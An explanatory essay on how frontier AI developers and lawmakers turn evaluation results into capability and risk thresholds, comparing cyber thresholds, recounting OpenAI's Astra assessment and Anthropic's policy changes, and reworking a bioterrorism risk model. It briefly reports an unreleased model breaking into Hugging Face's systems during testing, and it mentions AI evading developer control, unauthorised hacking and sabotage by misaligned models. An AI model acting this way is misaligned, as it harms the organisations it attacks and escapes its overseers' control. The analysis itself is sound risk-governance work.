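# How AI safety researchers turn evaluation results into risk thresholds, and why common thresholds are hard to agree

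## How a test result becomes a threshold

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Many of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The frameworks depend on thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk at which the company promises extra safeguards, a narrower release or a halt.

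Deciding where to put the threshold is difficult because a test score does not measure harm. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, researchers cannot tell from that figure how many more networks criminals will break into with its help, let alone whether the increase is tolerable. Getting from the score to a decision takes several steps of reasoning, and researchers disagree about most of them.

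### From evaluation to decision

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may involve a set of questions, a simulated computer network, or a trial in which only some volunteers have access to the model. Researchers use the results to infer a broader capability, such as being able to guide an untrained person through a certain kind of laboratory work. They may overestimate the capability if the test tasks are tidier than real ones, or underestimate it if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.

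A risk model is an explicit account of the steps between the capability and harm in the world, with estimates of how likely and how severe each outcome is. Its builders have to decide who would misuse the AI, how often they would try, and where they would fail without help. The answer to that last question sets the baseline, which is the level of risk or performance without the AI. The increase over the baseline is the uplift. An AI that repeats what any textbook explains may score very well on a test but provide almost no uplift.

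The risk model estimates expected harm by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results, usually over a year. Someone then compares the estimate with a limit and decides whether to release the AI model to everyone, offer it only to vetted customers, add safeguards or hold it back.

Developers often run a shorter version of this chain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the one at Google DeepMind. Staff first work out plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model and estimate the expected damage. They then write tasks that stand in for the abilities involved, define the level of ability at which misuse could occur, and map that level to a measurable score on the tasks. A model below the score supports an argument from inability, which holds that the model needs no special safeguards because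 it cannot do the dangerous thing. Forecasts of when models will reach the score give the company time to prepare. For models that have the ability, attacks by test teams can show how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but Shah and colleagues write that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

The limits themselves come in different kinds, and the words for them are easy to confuse:

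- A **capability threshold** is a stated level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or restrictions. Example: the model enables people with no biology training to complete a specified laboratory procedure.
- A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on harm, expressed as likelihood and severity. Example: access to the model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points.
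- A **red line** is a threshold that works as a prohibition. Example: no AI system may copy itself to other computers without human approval.

A developer whose model passes a capability threshold can usually continue once the promised safeguards are in place. A red line doesn't allow this, because its supporters consider anything beyond it unacceptable.

Several kinds of organisation work on these questions. Independent evaluators, the best known being the non-profit METR, design and run tests. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI study what the limits should be and who should set them. Governments have technical bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Developers also do much of the work, and outside evaluators depend on them for access. To investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the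 company supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

### The Seoul commitments

Much of the current effort to write down thresholds goes back to May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

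In the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws and policies, each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to monitor how close its models were to those thresholds, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

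The text doesn't give a figure for intolerable risk or specify what the thresholds should measure. Companies may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The only formal requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with thresholds that measure different things, and nobody could tell which was stricter.

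Crossing a "threshold" can have different consequences depending on how the word is used. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the commitments as "red lines" beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation. That is a conditional limit, closer to a capability threshold than to a flat prohibition. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, uses the word in a milder sense, for a point at which possible risks call for deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. Under that definition, crossing a threshold may lead only to more tests.

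To narrow the differences, 27 nations agreed at the end of the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' frameworks came sooner, but they vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds.

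### Setting the limit before the threshold

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable. The company would then model the ways its AI could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of capability where the risk would reach that limit.

Starting from risk is attractive because it makes the value judgement explicit. Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model can help a novice with a certain task. A reader can't tell from the capability threshold alone why the company chose that task and not a slightly easier one. Koessler and colleagues give an illustrative risk limit, under which the chance of cybercriminals using the model to cause a given amount of damage may rise only by a given number of percentage points. People outside the field can dispute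 a limit of this kind.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. For now, they advise against releasing a model on the basis that its estimated risk falls below a limit, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. The estimate needs figures for how many people want to cause a certain harm, how competent they are and how well defences hold, often for events with few or no precedents. A company choosing those figures shortly before a launch would also have a strong incentive to choose figures that favour release. Capabilities are easier to measure, and an outside evaluator can repeat the measurement. If risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part. They also regard regulators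 as the most legitimate bodies to ultimately define risk thresholds.

A capability threshold derived from a risk model is only as accurate as the model. If the model is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold is in the wrong place too, even though it looks like a precise score. But the procedure has people make the doubtful estimates once, in advance, where others can examine them and correct a particular number when evidence comes in. How much this helps depends on whether companies publish the estimates. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided on how to set the different kinds of threshold and did not agree on what a company should do after a breach.

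### A worked example

The arithmetic behind a simple risk model is short:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Most harmful projects succeed only if several steps all succeed. The probability of success is then the product of the probabilities for each step, provided that each one is the chance of passing that step after passing the earlier ones.

In an invented case of payment fraud against companies, criminals must pick a company that makes large payments (probability 0.5), get a message through to it (0.4), reach an employee with authority to pay (0.5) and persuade that employee (0.2). The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes a loss of $2 million, the baseline is 20 expected successes and $40 million in expected harm a year.

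Now an AI model becomes available that is good at persuasion. It might give criminals a new way of winning the employee over while the old way remains open. Where there are two alternative routes through a step, with probabilities *a* and *b*, the step fails only if both fail, so the chance of getting through is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the old route works 20% of the time and the new one 50%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, assuming the two fail independently. But employees who see through one approach may well see through the other. The true figure would then be lower, falling to 0.5 if the new route works on everyone the old one would have fooled.

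With the probability of the last step at 0.6, an attempt succeeds 6% of the time. Easier fraud also attracts more people, so we assume attempts rise to 1,500 a year. That gives 90 successes and an expected harm of $180 million, an increase of $140 million. Better persuasion alone would have added $80 million and the extra attempts alone $20 million, so the remaining $40 million comes from the two changes reinforcing each other.

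Suppose the risk threshold allows the model to add at most $100 million a year. An assessor who tested persuasion but forgot about the extra attempts would estimate $80 million and approve the model, even though the full calculation puts it over the limit.

The same calculation runs backwards. The most harm the limit allows is $140 million: the $40 million baseline plus $100 million. With 1,500 attempts, the first three steps as before and *p* for the last one, expected harm is

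1,500 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) × *p* × $2 million = $300 million × *p*

This stays within $140 million as long as *p* is no higher than 140/300, or about 0.47. That number is a capability threshold derived from a risk threshold. If the AI lets criminals persuade more than 47% of the employees they reach, the developer has to act.

The figure is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Changing them one at a time gives the following results.

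| Change to the example | Highest acceptable success rate at the last step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Attempts stay at 1,000 a year | 0.70 |
| Attempts rise to 2,000 a year | 0.35 |
| Each success costs $4 million | 0.30 |
| Added harm may not exceed $50 million | 0.30 |

The bottom two rows give the same threshold for different reasons, one because the assumed cost of a fraud is different and the other because the tolerance for harm is lower. If a company published only "0.30", a reader could not tell whether to dispute its factual assumptions or its values. This mix of assumptions and values is a large part of why common thresholds are hard to agree on. Two developers can agree on how much harm is tolerable and still set very different thresholds because one expects more people to attempt misuse.

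The 0.47 refers to real employees and real criminals, whom no developer can put in a laboratory, so it has to be converted into a test score. A trial might use volunteers playing accounts staff. If volunteers give in one and a half times as often as real staff, because no real money is at stake, the matching score in the trial is 0.70. That multiplier is also an estimate. A cautious developer would act at a lower score, to allow for error and for models that improve between tests.

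Another weakness of expected harm is that it treats very different futures as equal. Fifty frauds a year of $2 million each have the same expected cost, $100 million a year, as a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. Many people would accept the frauds more readily than the chance of disaster, so a risk threshold usually states severity and likelihood separately.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

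Two American states have written a level of severity into law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses or damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

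- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This exclusion is a legal version of the baseline. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

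New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now has the same definition. Its current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's numbers, listed behaviours and exclusions. Older summaries may describe the version enacted in December 2025, which used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage, so a stock market loss alone cannot meet the $1 billion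 threshold.

California also changed its figure. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people. The findings at the start of the enacted law contain no calculation for either number.

Compared with the definitions above, the statutory definition provides about half of a risk threshold. It specifies severity exactly but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so it gives a developer no probability to put into a risk model. It is also not a red line, since neither definition forbids a model that poses such a risk. The developer still has to decide which capabilities would create a catastrophic risk.

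The laws use another precise number to set their scope. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training compute is convenient for this purpose because it is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of danger. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* widely agreed that it should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks.

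A legal definition and a company's own limit can differ widely, as the invented fraud model shows. It causes $140 million of added harm a year, well over the limit in the example. But no single fraud comes near $1 billion, and humans direct all of them, so these frauds would not count as a catastrophic risk under either statute.

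## Developers' thresholds compared: one cyber danger, several definitions

California and New York leave developers to decide which capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and developers choose differently even when they consider the same danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects excerpts from the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven of the twelve list cyberattacks or malicious software among the dangers they cover, which makes cyberattacks a convenient example for comparison.

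A few terms from computer security recur in the definitions. An exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a flaw in its software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A hardened target is a system whose owners have put serious effort into defending it.

The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic (a developer of coding models) use the wording METR collected in December 2025. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying its Critical level in September 2026. Anthropic's entry is based on its July 2026 policy.

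| Developer and level | What takes a model over the threshold | Attacker named | Baseline named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, it finds and exploits zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None | None |
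| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None | The world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – |
| Meta | It automates break-ins to a well-protected corporate network, the use of critical zero-days, or large-scale scams | None | Black-market prices; the time human experts need |
| Microsoft, High | It gives "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill | None |
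| Microsoft, Critical | It helps a beginner exploit major flaws, or an expert carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Low skill; well-resourced expert | None |
| Amazon | It gives "material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating their use | Moderate skill | Public research and existing tools |
| Magic | It cuts the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure "by at least 10x", or gives a talented student a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure | Expert; student with three months and $1 million of computing | The expert's cost without the model |

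### Where the definitions part

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies OpenAI's two thresholds as based on capability and Google DeepMind's as based on outcome. A tester can check whether a model has a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, but no test of the model alone can establish the real-world result that Google DeepMind's threshold describes.

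OpenAI and Google DeepMind use more similar methods than their wording suggests. OpenAI models how each danger could lead to severe harm and derives its capability levels from that model. Google DeepMind also works from possible harms to the abilities they require. But OpenAI's definition gives the capability without the amount of harm behind it, while Google DeepMind's gives the harm without the capability. An outsider comparing the two has to work out what each definition omits.

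The definitions also differ on who receives the help. Microsoft's High level concerns people of low to medium skill, Amazon's threshold concerns someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Magic's includes experts. OpenAI doesn't specify an attacker, and at its Critical level the model might not need one. In a risk model, help for beginners mostly increases the number of attempts, while help for experts can increase the harm from each success. A developer that tests with only one group may therefore miss a model that is dangerous when the other uses it.

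Developers also use different baselines, and the choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI specifies no baseline for its cyber thresholds, but its biological weapons threshold compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon compares a model with publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search, but it is unclear whether those tools include a rival's chatbot.

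Suppose that 10% of moderately skilled attackers succeed at some task with the tools of 2021, and that three successive AI models raise the figure to 20%, 30% and 40%. Suppose "material" help means an increase of 15 percentage points. Measured against the 2021 baseline, the second model crosses the threshold and the third is well past it. Measured against the tools available just before its release, each model adds only 10 points, so none crosses the threshold, even though together they quadruple the success rate. A fixed baseline, however, eventually requires a developer to restrict abilities that anyone can get from a free downloadable model, which inconveniences legitimate users and stops few attackers.

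Developers mostly use adjectives such as "meaningful", "material" and "sufficient" to define how much help counts. Magic's tenfold cost reduction is the clearest exception. Meta has some measurable conditions too, including zero-days that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find and exploit. But it also bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which could exclude a model that only makes an already feasible attack much easier.

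None of the definitions in the table specifies which test determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, since risk assessment methods are still new. Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that they might miss emerging risks or be much stricter than the real threshold. xAI does specify a test for biology and chemistry, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal benchmark. xAI, at least, can check this easily, but the test measures how often the model refuses, so a model with all the dangerous knowledge can still pass.

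### How one model gets several verdicts

An AI model that can guide a beginner through a highly disruptive cyberattack, but cannot operate a computer itself, would meet Microsoft's High threshold. It would not meet Amazon's or Meta's thresholds, which require automation. OpenAI's High level is harder to apply to this model because automation is only one example of how a model might remove a bottleneck.

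An AI might be able to break into a well-defended corporate network unaided, but need several weeks and $200,000 worth of computing, when criminals on the black market would do the job for $50,000. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't consider cost, so this model would cross it. Meta's threshold requires the automated attack to be much cheaper than the black market or to take little time, so the model wouldn't cross it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the extra harm, which might be small if hardly anyone would pay for the slower, more expensive method. The model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's, a possibility that Anterola and colleagues point out.

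In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, at High. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it described the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Its training data might have included material from the benchmark, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT‑5.6 Sol and also found and used two zero-days. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and made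 working exploits from them.

The evidence is strong, but OpenAI still had to interpret its own wording. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert assessments OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. The case also shows why developers hesitate to write a particular benchmark into a threshold. ExploitBench had become saturated, meaning models scored too high for it to distinguish between them, and the possible leak into the training data made even the perfect score hard to interpret.

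The same results would not be conclusive under every other framework. They fairly closely match the part of Microsoft's Critical level about experts attacking hardened targets. They don't show whether the model would meet Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's account contains no estimate of how many attackers would use such a model or how much damage they would do. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to compare them with.

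OpenAI released Astra even though the model had reached Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September as GPT‑6 Astra. The company planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

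In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it would revise its framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. One reason was that during testing, an unreleased model (not Astra) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A threshold doesn't protect against a capability that the developer hasn't noticed, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

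### Anthropic's policy without a cyber threshold

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

Even before the 2026 changes, Anthropic's policy had not settled how to treat cyberattacks. Version 2.2, from May 2025, listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as something to investigate. Anthropic set no threshold because it did not yet know where to put one or which safeguards it should require. It added that by the time models had this ability, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same capabilities.

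Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic dropped the cyber category from it. Four later revisions did not bring it back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has thresholds for four situations:

- help with known types of chemical and biological weapons;
- help with novel ones;
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers and which could carry out sabotage;
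- automation of research, above all AI research.

Version 3 makes a larger change to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. Version 3 also replaces fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement that developers make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

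Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed theirs. But "highly capable" here means one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was exceptional at hacking but fell short of that threshold would trigger neither promise.

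Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

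The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He credited the company with announcing the change openly, but argued that the change would make trust and coordination harder, both between developers and with governments. In a second post, he described version 3 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Readers then have to trust the company's judgement instead of checking its conduct against a rule.

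The collective action argument doesn't explain why the policy has no cyber threshold, because Anthropic could have included one in its recommendations for the industry without promising to act on it alone. Version 3.4 gives no reason for the omission. The policy does reserve "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents, so it may have obligations on cyber risk that do not appear in the policy.

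Anthropic has no such threshold, but it has still responded to the danger. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a new model on 30 November 2026. The company thought that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help malicious users or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei said the classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse, were not yet good enough, and that the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The decision is some evidence that Anthropic will not always put speed first. However, Johnson's report does not connect it with any threshold in the policy, and outsiders still have no published level of cyber ability at which they could expect the company to do the same again.

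In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The safeguards required at a threshold could therefore become weaker even if the threshold's wording stayed the same.

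### Counting promises and grading them

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks looked for nine elements and recorded which companies had included each one. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven describe how they will protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The count is lower for the elements that give a threshold its force:

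| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

The last row matters because a model can stay below even a well-worded threshold if testers underestimate its abilities.

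Such a count shows whether a promise exists but not how good it is. Anthropic was counted among the nine companies with capability thresholds although it had already deferred its cyber threshold, and Google DeepMind's "severe scale" counts the same as Magic's tenfold cost reduction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded quality, and the results were much less favourable. A company that adopted every leading practice would score 54%, about three times the median, so the typical framework scored roughly 18%. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, but a common standard based only on the best current practices would still miss nearly half the marks.

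### The case for a common minimum

Wilber Sean Anterola of Brown University, Matthew Ball, Luis F. Lafuerza, and Markov Grey of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'Intelligence Artificielle (CeSIA), a French AI safety centre, published their proposal for such a standard in July 2026. They define harmonisation as a common minimum threshold together with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. Auditors could use the shared measurements immediately, and if governments later created a regulator with the necessary powers, it could enforce the minimum.

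They argue that the current differences between thresholds permit a race to the bottom. When nobody can compare thresholds or check them from outside, a company can release a model quickly or with few restrictions and still claim commitments like those of its competitors. Competitors with stricter safeguards bear the cost without getting visible credit, so they come under pressure to relax them. With a common minimum, outsiders could see which companies had fallen below it.

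OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety requirements depend on what rivals do, which supports part of this argument. But Anthropic said it was worried about rivals with weak safeguards, and better measurement alone would not make those rivals improve. Anterola and colleagues accept that consequences depend on an enforcement mechanism that does not yet exist. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

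To compare thresholds for misuse, Anterola and colleagues translate their wording into expected harm. They work out an illustrative minimum for cyber risk but find too little evidence to set one for biology. For automated AI research, they use the pace of AI progress instead of expected harm. They consider OpenAI's High level for cyber and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold close enough to reconcile, because both describe roughly the same harm, namely large-scale attacks on defended targets. They think companies cannot currently harmonise thresholds at OpenAI's Critical level, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent. But their comparison covers only those three companies. Microsoft's Critical level, like OpenAI's, concerns novel attacks on hardened targets, so it could be another starting point for a common threshold at that level.

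## A bioterrorism model that converts help for novices into expected deaths

Anterola and colleagues looked for a common minimum in biology but found too little evidence to set one. Righetti (2025) had already attempted the kind of calculation that such a minimum would need. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, his paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from a hypothetical test result and estimates how many more people a year would die if an AI model achieved it.

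He considers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so he regards the result as closer to a lower bound on biological risk.

The hypothetical threshold has two parts. The first is that, in a three-month randomised trial, access to AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can produce a virus as complex as influenza. The second is that AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

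If AI reached both parts and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). He values the 12,000 extra deaths at $8.75 million each, a figure from the US emergency management agency, which gives about $100 billion a year ($10 billion to $1 trillion). This total leaves out illness and lost economic output. The summary on GovAI's website gives somewhat different numbers: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

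### Where the six numbers come from

The model multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti works out the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, STEM graduates and everyone else, because the groups differ so much in size and skill.

The model's estimate of the number of people has the strongest evidence behind it. It is based on American degree statistics and an estimate of how many graduates could afford the equipment, scaled up to the world.

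Laboratory success is the chance that someone could make the virus under ideal conditions. Experts disagree strongly about it. For STEM graduates, an earlier panel of 12 experts had put it between 0% and 5%, a larger survey implied about 1%, and a comparison with error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, gave 0.02%. He settled on 1% for the graduates and 20% for the PhDs, for whom the same methods gave 11% to 75%. The chance depends partly on how long attackers keep trying. He estimates from past terrorist plots, checked loosely against data on diets and gym memberships, that 32% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year.

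Operational success is the chance that a person with the laboratory skills would also get past obstacles in the real world, such as the police. Here he used historical cases. A database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons records 263 successes, but only 10 out of 48 when individuals sought biological agents. He also looked at presidential assassination plots and elaborate heists. (His summary table labels this row as the share of people "caught or stopped", but his arithmetic treats the figures as the share who get through.)

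Willingness is the share of people who would try in a given year. He and a colleague found about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon. For comparison, about one in 10 million Americans tries to assassinate the president each year. Some forecasters he surveyed gave rates thousands of times higher, but he suspects they misread the question.

He puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%. This number relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds much of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't check it properly. His estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, comes from records of natural epidemics since 1600.

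### Redoing the calculation

At the baseline, 1% of 20 million STEM graduates, or 200,000 people, could do the laboratory work. About 26% of them, or 52,000, would also overcome the operational obstacles. If 0.03 per million of these people try each year, there would be 0.0016 attacks a year, or one every 640 years. With the AI, 11% of the graduates could do the laboratory work and the share who try each year doubles, which gives 0.034 attacks a year, or one every 29 years.

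| Before → after the AI reaches the threshold | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

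Adding the three groups gives 0.0081 attacks a year before and 0.0568 after. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives a yearly probability of 0.16% before and 1.1% after, close to Righetti's figures. Multiplying that probability by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,100 deaths a year before and 28,400 after, which is twice what he reports.

The difference arises because his published figures are medians. He ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every factor from its range, and reported the middle result. A few enormous simulated epidemics pull the average far above the median. Expected harm is an average, so 14,000 deaths a year understates it. Even 28,400 is probably too low, because the willingness rates are also middle values from lopsided ranges. A regulator with a limit of, say, 20,000 expected deaths a year could approve or reject the same AI depending on which statistic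 the assessor used.

In the calculation, the share of attacks by PhDs also falls from about three-quarters at the baseline to a fifth afterwards, when most come from STEM graduates.

### Which assumptions move the answer

The ten-point uplift explains only about a third of the increase. If laboratory success among STEM graduates rises to 11% and nothing else changes, the table's values give about 11,900 deaths a year. The other 16,500 arise because Righetti assumes that AI would also double the success rate of PhDs, multiply the rate for people without science degrees by ten, and make everyone except the PhDs twice as willing to try. The trial that defines the threshold would measure none of these effects. Without the change in willingness, the total falls from 28,400 to 17,200.

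The second part of the threshold, help with attack planning, doesn't change the estimate of expected deaths, because he leaves operational success as it was. AI would help with planning, but the people it newly enables would be less able on average than those who could have succeeded anyway. He expects these two effects to roughly cancel, though he has no measurement of either.

The model may also overestimate how much a gain measured in a trial would help real attackers. Volunteers in a three-month trial are paid to turn up, but by his own estimate only about a third of attackers who begin would last three months. If the ten-point increase applied only to those who lasted, the increase for the whole group would be closer to three points. Attackers who worked for a year might gain more than ten points, so the error could be smaller.

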